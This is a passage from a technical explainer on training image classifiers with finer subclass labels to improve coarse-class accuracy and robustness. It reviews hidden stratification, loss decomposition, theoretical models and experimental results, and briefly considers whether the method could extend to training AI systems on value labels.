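# Training on finer labels to make coarse classification more robust, and whether the method carries over to values

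## What it means to train on finer labels than the task needs

Fine-grained training teaches a classifier broad categories by training it on narrower ones. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. If the task is only to tell animals from vehicles, the obvious approach is to label every training photograph "animal" or "vehicle" and train on those two labels. Fine-grained training instead means labeling the same photographs "cat", "dog", "car" or "truck", training the classifier to tell all four apart, and merging its four answers into two at the end.

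Training a model to make finer distinctions than its task needs sometimes helps. A well-known skin-lesion classifier learned specific diseases, although the clinical task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method with a simpler example, in which a model that only has to separate animals from vehicles is trained on the labels cat, dog, car and truck. In the paper's experiments, finer labels raised accuracy on the broad classes in some settings and lowered it in others.

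The coarse class is the broad category that counts for the score, here animal or vehicle. A subclass is a narrower category that lies wholly inside one coarse class, as "cat" lies inside "animal", so knowing a photograph's subclass settles its coarse label. "Red things" is not a subclass, because it includes both animals and vehicles. Label granularity is how finely the labels divide a given body of data. Going from two labels to four keeps the same photographs but adds detail about each one, which somebody has to supply.

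### Scores, probabilities and loss

A neural-network classifier ends in one raw score for each category. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results:

p(k) = exp(u_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

where u_k is the score for category k. Scores of 1.61 for cat, 0.69 for dog, 0.69 for car and 0 for truck become roughly 5, 2, 2 and 1 after the first step, and 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 after the division. The probabilities always add up to 1.

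Training also needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are, usually cross-entropy loss. For a single photograph, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the photograph shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a much higher loss than a hesitant one. The training program averages the loss over many photographs and adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the average.

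### The two ways to train

Coarse training applies this recipe to two categories, while fine-grained training applies it to four and then needs an aggregation rule to turn four probabilities into two. The usual rule is to add the probabilities of the subclasses in each coarse class, though one could also take the coarse class of the most likely subclass. Addition works because every photograph belongs to exactly one subclass, so the chance that it shows an animal is the chance that it shows a cat plus the chance that it shows a dog. With cat at 0.5, dog at 0.2, car at 0.2 and truck at 0.1, "animal" gets 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and "vehicle" gets 0.3, so the answer is "animal".

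Only four-label training penalises the network for confusing a cat with a dog. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and the network gives cat a probability of 0.5 and dog 0.2, so "animal" gets 0.7. The four-label loss is −ln 0.5, about 0.69, and the two-label loss is −ln 0.7, about 0.36. If the network moves 0.1 from dog to cat, "animal" stays at 0.7 and the two-label loss stays the same, but the four-label loss drops to 0.51. Four-label training therefore keeps changing the network to improve a distinction that the final score ignores. Those further changes may or may not help it separate animals from vehicles.

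A comparison of the two has to hold everything else equal. Pirovano and colleagues sized their main networks so that the coarse and fine versions had roughly the same number of adjustable weights. They scored both versions by the share of test examples they put in the right coarse class, so the fine version is still correct if it mistakes a cat for a dog, because both are in the same coarse class. In most of their experiments, they repeated the comparison over 30 training runs from different random starting points, because accuracy varies by chance between runs.

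### Good averages and bad subclasses

Accuracy on a coarse class is an average over its subclasses, weighted by how common each one is. Take a coarse class in which one subclass makes up 95% of the examples and another makes up 5%. If the classifier gets 98% of the common subclass right and 60% of the rare one, its accuracy on the whole class is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.1% + 3.0% = 96.1%.

In a thousand examples, that is 19 errors among 950 common ones and 20 errors among 50 rare ones. The rare subclass makes up a twentieth of the class but accounts for more than half of the errors, which the overall accuracy of 96.1% doesn't reveal. An improvement would also be hard to notice, because raising accuracy on the rare subclass from 60% to 90% would raise the overall figure by only 1.5 points.

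*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave the problem its name. Hidden stratification is poor accuracy on an unlabelled subclass, concealed by good average accuracy on its coarse class. The paper's clearest case is a classifier that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A radiologist then sorted the collapsed-lung images by whether they showed a chest drain, and the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. A drain is the common treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed-lung images in the test set showed one. So the classifier did worse on the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

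The gap between a classifier's overall accuracy and its accuracy on its worst subclass can be wide. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier to tell blond people from everyone else in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Only 6% of the blond faces are male. Ordinary training gave 95.7% accuracy overall and 40.3% on the worst subclass. The paper attributes such gaps to two causes. First, training minimises the average loss, which a rare subclass barely affects. Second, some subclasses look more like the opposing coarse class, which sets a minimum error that no training method can reduce. Knowing the subclass labels can therefore correct the effects of rarity, but not this minimum error.

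Recent audits still find classifiers whose overall accuracy hides much lower accuracy in some groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examined a classifier for enlarged hearts that was 87% accurate overall. Accuracy was at least 80% in every group defined by recorded facts such as age, sex, race and other findings on the X-ray. But a clustering algorithm, which groups images that neural networks represent in similar ways, found a group with 61% accuracy. In that group, the classifier caught 98% of the true cases but correctly cleared only 2% of the people without the condition. (These groups mix patients with and without enlarged hearts, so they are not strictly subclasses, but averaging hides the errors in the same way.) In face analysis, *CIFA* (2026) reports a classifier with 92.34% accuracy overall and 65.91%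 in its worst subgroup. A different network design raised overall accuracy by 1.3 points and worst-subgroup accuracy by 8.3.

The remedy at the measuring stage is to report worst-subclass accuracy, which is coarse accuracy on the subclass the classifier handles worst. This requires subclass labels only on the test data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that nobody has to relabel a large training set, so a classifier trained on two coarse labels can still be scored by subclass. The main hazard is having too few test images in a subclass. With 30 images and a true accuracy of 60%, chance would typically move the measured figure by about 9 points either way. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which deals with simulated samples of people, similarly warns that a subgroup with thirty human respondents cannot support a strong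 claim in either direction.

### Four meanings of "more robust"

The claim that finer labels make a classifier more robust may refer to any of four results. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines robustness as the relative stability of one thing under specified changes in another, with a stated range of changes and a stated tolerance. For each claim, it helps to ask what is meant to stay stable and under what change.

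Higher average accuracy is the weakest sense of "more robust". The test examples come from the same subclasses as the training examples, in the same proportions and under the same conditions, so average accuracy doesn't measure stability under change. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness separately from performance, so a classifier that is equally bad in training and in testing counts as robust. Average accuracy still belongs on the list because Pirovano and colleagues measured it, and readers can easily mistake a gain in it for a stronger kind of robustness.

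Worst-subclass accuracy is the lowest that overall accuracy can go if the proportions of the subclasses shift after training, provided the classifier does as well as before on each subclass. In the worked example above, overall accuracy would fall from 96.1% to 60% if the population were made up entirely of the rare subclass. Overall and worst-subclass accuracy can also move in opposite directions. When Sohoni and colleagues trained on CelebA with a method that uses the true subclass labels to minimise the worst subclass's loss, accuracy on that subclass rose from 40.3% to 89.3% while overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.8%, a trade most people would accept.

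Resistance to perturbed or changed inputs concerns the same subclasses when they look different. The change may be an attack, such as the coloured patch cited by Freiesleben and Grote, which disabled the visual flow system of self-driving cars when placed in the scene. It may also be an ordinary change in conditions. A classifier for diabetic eye disease that had matched certified specialists could not grade many images from clinics in Thailand because of the lighting. Classifiers that are more accurate under the original conditions are often more accurate under new ones too, which makes raw comparisons misleading. Effective robustness is the accuracy under changed conditions beyond what accuracy under the original conditions predicts.

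*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests accuracy on unseen subclasses, such as whether a classifier whose training examples of "dog" were all poodles and terriers will call a Dalmatian a dog. An unseen subclass has no examples in the labelled training data, whereas in hidden stratification the examples are there and only the subclass label is missing. For a classifier trained on cat, dog, car and truck, a fox is unseen. The classifier has no output for "fox", and its four probabilities must add up to 1, so softmax spreads them over categories that are all wrong. If most of the probability falls on cat and dog, adding those two together still gives "animal", but nothing in the training loss directly ensures that it will fall there.

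A gain on one of these measures is poor evidence for a gain on another. Santurkar and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases when the test subclasses were new, and that training methods designed to resist perturbed inputs recovered only a few percentage points. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets and distinguished groups that are rare in training from groups that are absent from it. It found that the methods helped with some kinds of shift but not others.

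The question about values is closest to the one about unseen subclasses. Developers can train an AI system on value labels, which are judgements that an action or reply is good, bad, better or worse, such as "honest" or "harmful". In use, the system has to apply these labels to kinds of cases that nobody labelled, much as the animal classifier has to place a fox. Developers could split the broad labels, for example by dividing "dishonest" into outright falsehood and misleading omission, in the hope that a system trained on the finer distinctions will apply the broad label correctly to new cases. The analogy is imperfect because everyone agrees that a fox is an animal, but people may well disagree about whether a new kind of reply is dishonest, and then there is no settled answer to score the system against.

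## Why finer labels change what a network learns

Splitting the four-label loss into two parts shows what fine-grained training adds to coarse training, and when that addition might help or hurt the coarse answer.

### What the finer labels add to the loss

Take a photograph of a cat. The probability that the network gives to "cat" equals the probability it gives to "animal", multiplied by the share of that animal probability that falls on "cat":

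p(cat) = p(animal) × [p(cat) / p(animal)]

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln p(cat) = −ln p(animal) − ln [p(cat) / p(animal)]

The left-hand side is the four-label loss for this photograph, and −ln p(animal) is the two-label loss. The remaining term is the within-class loss, which measures how far the network confuses the cat with other animals. Pirovano and colleagues average over all the training examples and obtain

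fine loss = coarse loss + within-class loss

(Their paper prints the fine loss without its minus sign, but the identity needs it.)

In the earlier example, with cat at 0.5 and dog at 0.2, the fine loss was 0.693 and the coarse loss was 0.357. The difference is the within-class loss, −ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.336. Moving 0.1 from dog to cat leaves the coarse loss unchanged and cuts the within-class loss to 0.154, which is why the fine loss fell to 0.51.

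The within-class loss can stay large after the coarse loss has almost vanished. Suppose the network is shown a cat and gives "animal" a probability of 0.99, split into 0.50 for cat and 0.49 for dog. The coarse loss is only 0.01, so coarse training barely changes the weights. The within-class loss is still 0.68, so fine training keeps changing them.

Those further changes can help when the network has many weights and few training examples. Many settings of the weights then bring the coarse loss close to zero on the training examples, but some of them will do badly on new ones. The within-class loss favours the settings that also separate the subclasses. Pirovano and colleagues compare it to a regulariser, a term added to the loss to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. They expect the favoured solutions to generalise better, though the identity alone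 doesn't guarantee that.

When there are many examples and few weights, the same term can make coarse classification worse. The network may be unable to learn both the coarse and the fine distinctions well, and the weights with the lowest total loss may separate cats from dogs better but animals from vehicles worse. The conflict is mildest when boundary redundancy is low, because the coarse task then needs most of the boundaries between subclasses anyway.

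Pirovano and colleagues saw both effects in small networks that sorted images of cursive Japanese characters into two groups. With small training sets, the coarse and fine networks both fitted the training images almost perfectly, and the fine network did better on new images. With larger training sets, the fine network fell behind, and its coarse accuracy dropped on the training images too. Overfitting would have left training accuracy high, so the drop suggests that the fine network was underfitting.

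Fine labels do not always lower a larger network's training accuracy. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained an 18-layer network to tell fruit from vegetables. Fine labels raised its coarse accuracy on the training images from 91.8% to 95.4%. If fine labels act as a regulariser, their gains should be clearest where weights far outnumber examples. But in that regime, Pirovano and colleagues found a transition in the opposite direction for AlexNet, a deep image classifier, which they do not explain. The loss identity is exact, but the account of when its extra term helps is still partly conjecture.

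The "coarse loss" in the identity is the loss of the four-output network after its probabilities are added together, whereas the coarse network in the experiments is a separate one with a single output. So the identity describes what fine-grained training minimises, but we can't tell from it alone which of the two networks will make fewer coarse errors.

### More boundaries for a linear classifier

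An older explanation concerns the shape of the boundary between coarse classes. A linear classifier computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so with two labels its boundary is a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions. Suppose the input is a single number, and class A's examples lie near 0 and 10, while class B's lie near 5. With two labels, the classifier can cut the number line at only one point, so it puts at least one of the three groups in the wrong class.

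Splitting class A into "A-low" and "A-high" solves the problem. If A-low's score is 2.5 − x, B's is 0, and A-high's is x − 7.5, then A-low scores highest when x is below 2.5, B when x is between 2.5 and 7.5, and A-high when x is above 7.5. Merging the two A labels gives a coarse classifier with two cuts that classifies all three groups correctly. With more than one input variable, the subclass boundaries are straight lines or flat surfaces that join into a piecewise-linear boundary, which can follow a curve closely if it has enough pieces.

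Chen and colleagues trace this explanation to *Using Subclasses to Improve Classification Learning* (Hoffmann, Kwok and Compton), which studied learning algorithms on simulated data. In *Clustering Inside Classes Improves Performance of Linear Classifiers*, Fradkin (2008) tried the idea without human subclass labels, using a clustering algorithm to divide each class into groups of similar examples and training the classifier on those groups. On four benchmark datasets, Fradkin found that this could improve on ordinary training for two linear methods, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class.

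Chen and colleagues report that Fradkin found no such gain for SVMs with an RBF kernel. The abstract of Fradkin's paper mentions only the linear classifiers, so this half of the result is second-hand. An RBF kernel measures how similar two examples are by the distance between them, which lets the SVM draw curved boundaries, including closed ones. It can separate the examples near 5 from the rest with only two labels, so splitting class A would not let it draw any new kind of boundary.

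Finer labels may still help deep networks, even though these can also draw curved boundaries, because deep networks learn their features during training. Different labels can therefore change which features a network detects as well as where it draws the boundary. An RBF kernel, by contrast, fixes how similar any two examples are before training starts, and the labels only affect how the SVM weighs those similarities. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) reject the neural tangent kernel, a common mathematical model of networks, as unsuitable for studying label granularity because its features barely change during training.

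Chen and colleagues tested the boundary explanation on deep networks. They added a layer near a network's output so that it could form a piecewise-linear boundary over its high-level features, then trained the network from scratch on coarse labels. If finer labels helped only by supplying extra boundaries, the added layer should have produced a similar gain. The table gives coarse-label accuracy, in per cent, for five tasks built from standard photograph collections.

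| Task | Coarse labels | Fine labels | Coarse labels, extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | 98.42 | 99.20 | 98.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 coarse classes | 85.04 | 85.05 | 86.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 animal classes | 81.42 | 83.44 | 80.73 |
| ImageNet, dog or cat | 92.68 | 94.87 | 92.20 |
| ImageNet, fruit or vegetable | 89.65 | 93.15 | 89.67 |

On four of the five tasks, the extra layer reproduced little or none of the gain from fine labels. The exception was CIFAR-100 with 20 coarse classes, where the extra layer helped and fine labels did not. Chen and colleagues note that a larger network may be harder to train, which could hide some of the added layer's benefit. They conclude that extra nonlinearity is not the only reason fine labels help, and the figures don't support a much stronger claim.

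Another way to test the explanation is to randomise fine labels, which removes information without changing the number of outputs. Chen and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, randomising some labels within each coarse class, so a "cat" label might become "horse" but never "truck". With a 3% chance of randomising each label, the gain over coarse training shrank from 0.78 points to 0.13. At 10%, fine-grained training did 0.30 points worse than coarse training. This isn't a clean test, because wrong labels can themselves do harm, but extra outputs alone do not produce the gain.

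### How coarse labels leave features unlearned

If the content of the labels matters, it is probably because the labels affect which features the network learns. Chen and colleagues give an example in which every cat in the training photographs has whiskers and no dog does. A network trained on coarse labels can reach perfect training accuracy from whiskers alone, but it will fail on a cat whose whiskers are out of view. Whiskers don't distinguish a Persian from a Siamese, so a network trained on breeds has to learn about ears, tails and other features too. Some of those will still identify a cat when the whiskers are hidden.

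Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a simpler way to encourage the network to use more features. On the fruit-or-vegetable task, it helped much less than fine labels did. Dropout raised the accuracy of coarse training from 89.65% to 89.93%, while fine labels without dropout reached 93.15%.

Hong and colleagues expressed this intuition mathematically in their hierarchical multi-view model. An image in the model consists of many patches, each a list of d numbers. There are two coarse classes, such as dogs and cats, each with k subclasses, such as breeds. Each coarse class has one common feature, and each subclass has one subclass feature of its own. A feature is a direction in the d-dimensional space of patches. All the features are equally strong and at right angles to one another.

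An easy image of a poodle, for example, has about equal numbers of patches with the common dog feature and with the poodle feature. The rest of its patches are weak random noise. A hard image has the poodle feature but no common dog feature, like a close-up that shows only fur. It also has one or more patches with a faint trace of the common cat feature, and one patch of much stronger noise. A network can reliably classify a hard image as a dog only by using the poodle feature.

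The classifier is a small network with two layers. Each neuron in its first layer multiplies a patch by the neuron's weights, number by number, and adds up the results together with an adjustable constant called a bias. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. The score for label c is the sum of these outputs over all the patches p and all the neurons r that belong to that label:

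F_c = Σ_r Σ_p max(0, w_{c,r} · x_p + b_{c,r})

The biases are slightly negative, which stops thousands of tiny responses to noise from adding up to a large score.

Before training, the weights are random, so by chance one small group of neurons responds to the common dog feature and another to the poodle feature. Hong and colleagues call these neurons detectors. They prove that the groups for different features begin with nearly the same size and strength, so the network initially responds about equally to common and subclass features.

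Under coarse labels, a network learns common features faster than subclass features because they appear in more images. A training step strengthens a detector more when more images activate it and when the network is less confident in the correct label for those images. Suppose a batch has 5,000 dog images, 100 from each of 50 breeds. All 5,000 strengthen the detectors for the common dog feature, but only the 100 poodles strengthen the poodle detectors. The poodle detectors therefore grow about 50 times more slowly, or about k times more slowly with k subclasses.

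The slower detectors stay weak even with more training, because the detectors for the common feature remove most of the error first. Suppose the common feature's detectors add 10 to the "dog" score while the "cat" score stays near zero. Softmax then gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.00005, and the next training step shrinks in proportion to that probability. By then the poodle detectors add only about 10/50 = 0.2. (The theorems describe the limit as d grows very large, so these numbers only illustrate the ratio.) The network classifies every easy dog correctly but responds only weakly to the features of any particular breed.

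Breed labels remove the imbalance. Poodle images strengthen the neurons for "poodle", and all of them contain both the common dog feature and the poodle feature. Because the two features are equally frequent in these images, their detectors grow at similar speeds. The common feature remains useful because it still separates poodles from cats. By the end of training, the network responds strongly to both features and can recognise a hard image from the poodle feature alone.

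### The two theorems

Hong and colleagues prove that when k is at least a sufficiently high power of the logarithm of d, training on easy images with coarse labels almost certainly brings the training loss close to zero. The error rate on new easy images also goes to zero as d grows. On hard images, the error rate stays above some fixed positive level for any training time that is polynomial in d (bounded by a fixed power of d), which is the usual mathematical stand-in for a practical amount of training.

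With fine labels, the setting is the same except that k must also be at most d^0.4. The error rate then goes to zero on both easy and hard images, within a training time polynomial in d. To get a coarse answer from the fine network, Hong and colleagues take the coarse class of the highest-scoring subclass instead of adding probabilities. Their paper is about pretraining, in which a network trains on one set of labels before further training on another, but their theory covers the fine network's error on the coarse task without that further training, so it applies directly to fine-grained training as described here.

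k has a lower limit because, with too few subclasses, their features are not rare enough for coarse training to neglect them. The upper limit, about 40 subclasses when d is 10,000 and about 250 when d is a million, excludes extremely fine labels. If every image had its own label, a network could tell the labels apart only by trivial details. Hong and colleagues' experiments confirmed that labels can be too fine.

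Taken literally, though, the two limits can hardly ever both hold. The conditions in the paper's appendix require k to exceed roughly (ln d)^20. If the unspecified constants are all 1, that is above the upper limit of d^0.4 until d has more than 120 digits. Proofs of this kind often need such extreme sizes, and Hong and colleagues believe a wider range of settings would also work, but they have not proved it. The theorems show that the mechanism is possible in principle but do not predict how much a real classifier would gain.

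The mechanism also explains little for tasks with only a few subclasses. In the example with cats, dogs, cars and trucks, each coarse class has two subclasses, so the common detectors would grow only about twice as fast, which is probably too small a difference to leave the subclass features unlearned. Pirovano and colleagues' main experiments had four subclasses in each coarse class, so the gains they found probably need another explanation, such as the regulariser effect.

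### How much depends on the assumptions

Hong and colleagues' small network leaves out the main drawback of fine-grained training. Every label has its own neurons, and there are enough of them to detect every feature, so learning to recognise poodles takes nothing away from recognising dogs. In Pirovano and colleagues' networks, all the outputs share one hidden layer, so the subclasses compete for a limited number of neurons. Hong and colleagues' theorems therefore cannot reproduce the drawback seen in those experiments. The second layer's weights also stay fixed at 1, and the patches already contain the features, whereas a deep network has to build its features over many layers. Hong and colleagues suggest treating each patch as the output of a deeper network's middle layer, which makes the model more realistic but does not explain how that layer learned.

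The theory also assumes plenty of data. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, an earlier version of the same work, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) specify a fresh set of examples at every training step. The regulariser account makes the opposite assumption and predicts the largest gains when data is scarce. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different errors. More easy images can fix errors caused by seeing too few examples, but in Hong and colleagues' model, a coarse-trained network never learns to classify hard images, however many easy ones it sees.

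That last result depends heavily on training with easy images only. Real training sets also contain some hard images, such as close-ups of fur. A coarse-trained network would get many of these wrong, so the hard images would keep strengthening the subclass detectors after the easy ones stopped having much effect. With unlimited fresh data, even a small share of hard images would probably teach the network some subclass features eventually. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their setting exaggerates the effect. They argue that a network trained on a real, finite dataset may overfit before it learns the rarer features, but leave that case to future work.

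The explanation also makes the strong assumption that labels contain no errors. A detector for the poodle feature grows quickly under fine labels because every image labelled "poodle" contains that feature, and each labelling mistake weakens the connection. When Chen and colleagues gave each label a 3% chance of being randomised on CIFAR-10, the gain from fine labels almost disappeared, which suggests that it can be fragile. However, the gain on that task was only 0.78 points without the noise, so other tasks might tolerate more.

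The theorems also assume that all subclasses are equally common in training, so they explain why a coarse-trained network might struggle with unusual images of any breed, but not why such a network might do worse on a rare breed than on a common one. The growth argument suggests that a rarer subclass would have even weaker detectors under coarse labels. If so, finer labels might help with hidden stratification, but neither theorem proves this.

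Finally, every hard test image belongs to a subclass that was present in training. The poodle in the close-up is unusual because its common features are missing, but the network has already trained on the poodle feature in thousands of easy images. If a breed were absent from training, the network would have seen no examples of that breed's feature, so the theorems don't guarantee that finer labels would help.

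## Checking whether finer labels will raise coarse accuracy

These explanations do not predict how much finer labels will help on a particular task, so that has to be tested by experiment. Most published comparisons measure only average accuracy, and only on subclasses present in training.

### Gains on photographs

Chen and colleagues ran the early experiments that made the method seem reliable. They trained each network twice on the same photographs, once with coarse labels and once with fine ones, and changed only the last layer, which needs one output per label. To score a fine-trained network, they took its most likely subclass and looked up the coarse class it belongs to. The table lists the gains on their five tasks.

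| Task | Coarse classes | Subclasses | Training images | Gain (points) | Share of coarse errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | 2 | 10 | 50,000 | 0.78 | 49% |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | 20 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, animals | 10 | 50 | 25,000 | 2.02 | 11% |
| ImageNet, dog or cat | 2 | 10 | 13,000 | 1.99 | 27% |
| ImageNet, fruit or vegetable | 2 | 17 | 22,000 | 3.50 | 34% |

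(The paper's main table gives 94.67% for dogs against cats with fine labels, but two later tables give 94.87%. The gain shown here uses the lower figure.)

The gain of 0.78 points on CIFAR-10 roughly halved the error rate, because coarse training got only 1.58% of the test photographs wrong. Chen and colleagues give a single figure for each setting and don't report how much it varies between training runs, but their other CIFAR-10 results suggest that the gain isn't just chance. Coarse-trained networks scored within 0.1 points of one another whether they had dropout, an extra layer or neither, and a fine-trained network with dropout scored 0.6 points higher than the best of them.

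The training settings may have favoured fine labels, though. Chen and colleagues took their network designs and settings from earlier work and did not tune them further for fine-grained training, which they believe put fine-grained training at a disadvantage. But researchers usually train on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with all 10 or 100 labels, so the borrowed settings may already suit the fine task better than the coarse one.

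Fine labels also reduced the number of images needed. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on random samples of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training images, with more passes over the smaller samples so that every network received the same number of weight updates. On CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet tasks, training with fine labels on 40% of the images gave higher accuracy than training with coarse labels on all of them. For CIFAR-10, this meant 20,000 images instead of 50,000. On the CIFAR-100 animals task, training with fine labels took 80% of the images to match training with coarse labels on all of them. On the 20-class task, fine labels had a clear advantage only when the sample was below 40%.

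### Does the gain shrink as coarse classes multiply?

Chen and colleagues varied the number of coarse classes taken from CIFAR-100 to explain the missing gain on the 20-class task. The gain from finer labels was 2.69 points with 5 classes, 2.02 with 10, 0.16 with 15 and 0.01 with 20. They argue that a network has to learn more features to separate more coarse classes, so finer labels add less.

*Grafit* (2020) reports a similar result for a larger task. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, then given a new linear classifier for 127 coarse classes, reached 87.9% accuracy. The same network trained on coarse labels throughout reached 87.6%.

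However, the CIFAR-100 experiment varied more than the number of classes. The five classes in the smallest task were all groups of mammals, such as large carnivores. The ten-class task added other animals and people, and the larger tasks added things that are easy to tell from animals, such as trees and vehicles. The training set also grew from 12,500 images to 50,000. Any of these changes could have reduced the gain. Fine labels helped on small samples of the 20-class task, which suggests that the amount of data mattered.

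The skin-lesion classifier mentioned at the start goes against the simple rule that more coarse classes mean less gain. It comes from Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. They had 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases, which dermatologists had arranged in a tree with broad groups at the top. Many of the diseases had too few images to learn from, so an algorithm chose the training labels. It started at the top of the tree and made a group into one label if the group held fewer than 1,000 images. Otherwise, it split the group into its branches and repeated the test on each. This produced 757 training classes, averaging about 170 images each.

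Esteva and colleagues added up the network's probabilities for the 757 classes within each broad group. They compared the result with a network trained directly on the broad groups, using nine-fold cross-validation, in which each ninth of the images takes a turn as the test set. Fine labels raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.1% with three broad groups (benign, malignant and non-neoplastic), and from 48.9% to 55.4% with nine. The standard deviation across folds was between 0.8 and 1.9 points.

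So the gain was larger with nine coarse classes than with three, perhaps because the nine groups were much harder to tell apart. The comparison is weakened by its validation labels, because the dermatologists who assigned them did not always have a biopsy to confirm the disease. Esteva and colleagues are better known for showing that their classifier matched at least 21 dermatologists on biopsy-proven images. That result is not evidence for finer labels, because they did not report how a coarse-trained network did on the same test.

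### Measuring which distinctions are hard

Chen and colleagues suspected that the gain depends on which subclasses the network confuses, and proposed the Average Confusion Ratio to measure this. It takes a fine-trained network's mistakes on the test images and compares two averages:

ACR = (average mistakes per pair of subclasses in different coarse classes) / (average mistakes per pair of subclasses in the same coarse class)

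Suppose a four-label network mistakes 40 cats for dogs, 40 dogs for cats, 40 cars for trucks and 40 trucks for cars, but makes only 2 mistakes of every other kind, such as calling a cat a car. If the coarse classes are animals and vehicles, the average number of mistakes of each kind is 2 between classes and 40 within them, so the ratio is 2/40 = 0.05. If cats and trucks instead form one coarse class, and dogs and cars the other, the average within classes falls to 2. Of the eight kinds of mistake between classes, four have 40 cases and four have 2, so the average is 21 and the ratio is 21/2 = 10.5.

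A high ratio means that the coarse task also requires the hardest distinctions between subclasses. Chen and colleagues expected finer labels to help more in such cases, and tested this by regrouping the ten CIFAR-10 subclasses in nine other ways. Finer labels helped with every grouping, and the gain tended to rise with the ratio. The gain was smallest, at 0.78 points, for the natural split into animals and vehicles. It was largest, at 2.78 points, when planes, cars, cats and deer formed one class and the remaining six subclasses formed the other.

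Much of that pattern may reflect the difficulty of the coarse task. Finer labels removed 34% to 49% of the coarse errors in each of the ten groupings, with the highest share for animals against vehicles. Harder groupings gained more points of accuracy largely because they had more errors to remove. The ratio can still be useful to someone who cares about points of accuracy, but these results are weak evidence that finer labels work better when the coarse and fine distinctions coincide.

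The ratio also can't be calculated until late in the process, because it requires subclass labels for the test images and a network already trained on fine labels. After that, the same table of mistakes can be used to calculate the ratio for any grouping of the subclasses.

### Boundaries that the coarse task does not need

Pirovano and colleagues use "boundary redundancy" to mean the degree to which separating the subclasses needs boundaries that the coarse task does not. A network that labels cats, dogs, cars and trucks separately has to draw six boundaries, one for each pair. Separating animals from vehicles takes only four. It does not need the boundaries between cat and dog or between car and truck, which are probably the hardest two. If one coarse class instead holds cats and trucks and the other holds dogs and cars, the two unneeded boundaries are the easy ones between cat and truck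 and between dog and car. Redundancy is then lower because little of the work of separating the subclasses is wasted.

Pirovano and colleagues trained small networks on three groupings of these four subclasses. They judged by eye that the groupings had high, medium and low redundancy. With high redundancy (animals against vehicles), fine-grained training did not beat coarse training at any training-set size. With low redundancy, it consistently did better. With medium redundancy, it did better when images were scarce and worse when they were plentiful.

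They saw the same switch on all four of their image datasets (handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). Each task had two coarse classes with four subclasses each, and each network had one hidden layer, with 10 neurons or, for CIFAR-10, 60. Fine-grained training did better when the training set was small or the hidden layer large, and coarse training did better in the opposite cases. The advantage of fine labels generally grew with the number of weights per training image. A 10-neuron network for the digits has about 7,900 weights, or 6.6 per image with 1,200 images and 0.8 with 10,000. The ratio at which fine labels began to help differed between datasets, so no single ratio separates gains from losses.

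Pirovano and colleagues also found the switch in non-image data, when predicting a patch of land's forest type from 54 map variables. They grouped six forest types into two coarse classes of three.

### Controlling redundancy with circles

Judging redundancy by eye can lead to errors, so Pirovano and colleagues also built a dataset in which they could set the redundancy exactly. The points lie on concentric circles that alternate between coarse classes A and B, starting with A for the innermost circle. With eight circles, each coarse class has four circles and four subclasses.

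In the simplest version, each circle is its own subclass. Separating the subclasses then requires exactly the same boundaries as separating the coarse classes, and redundancy is zero. Reassigning some points on each circle to other subclasses of the same coarse class raises redundancy. If 70% of a circle's points belong to its main subclass and 30% to another, redundancy is 0.3. With eight circles, the maximum is 0.75, when each circle has equal shares of its coarse class's four subclasses. The points and coarse labels stay the same, so any change in the results must come from how the points are divided into subclasses.

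Fine-grained training beat coarse training when there were few points, and its accuracy fell as redundancy rose. With more points, only the low-redundancy versions kept an advantage. At zero redundancy, fine-grained training never did worse than coarse training. These results are the strongest evidence that redundancy itself affects the gain, although points on circles are far simpler than photographs.

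Finer labels may also help training find the right boundaries, which is different from choosing among solutions that already fit the training data. Pirovano and colleagues think this happened with the circles. Those data contain almost no noise, so accuracy was about the same on training points as on new ones, and overfitting cannot explain the coarse network's errors.

### The reversal in AlexNet

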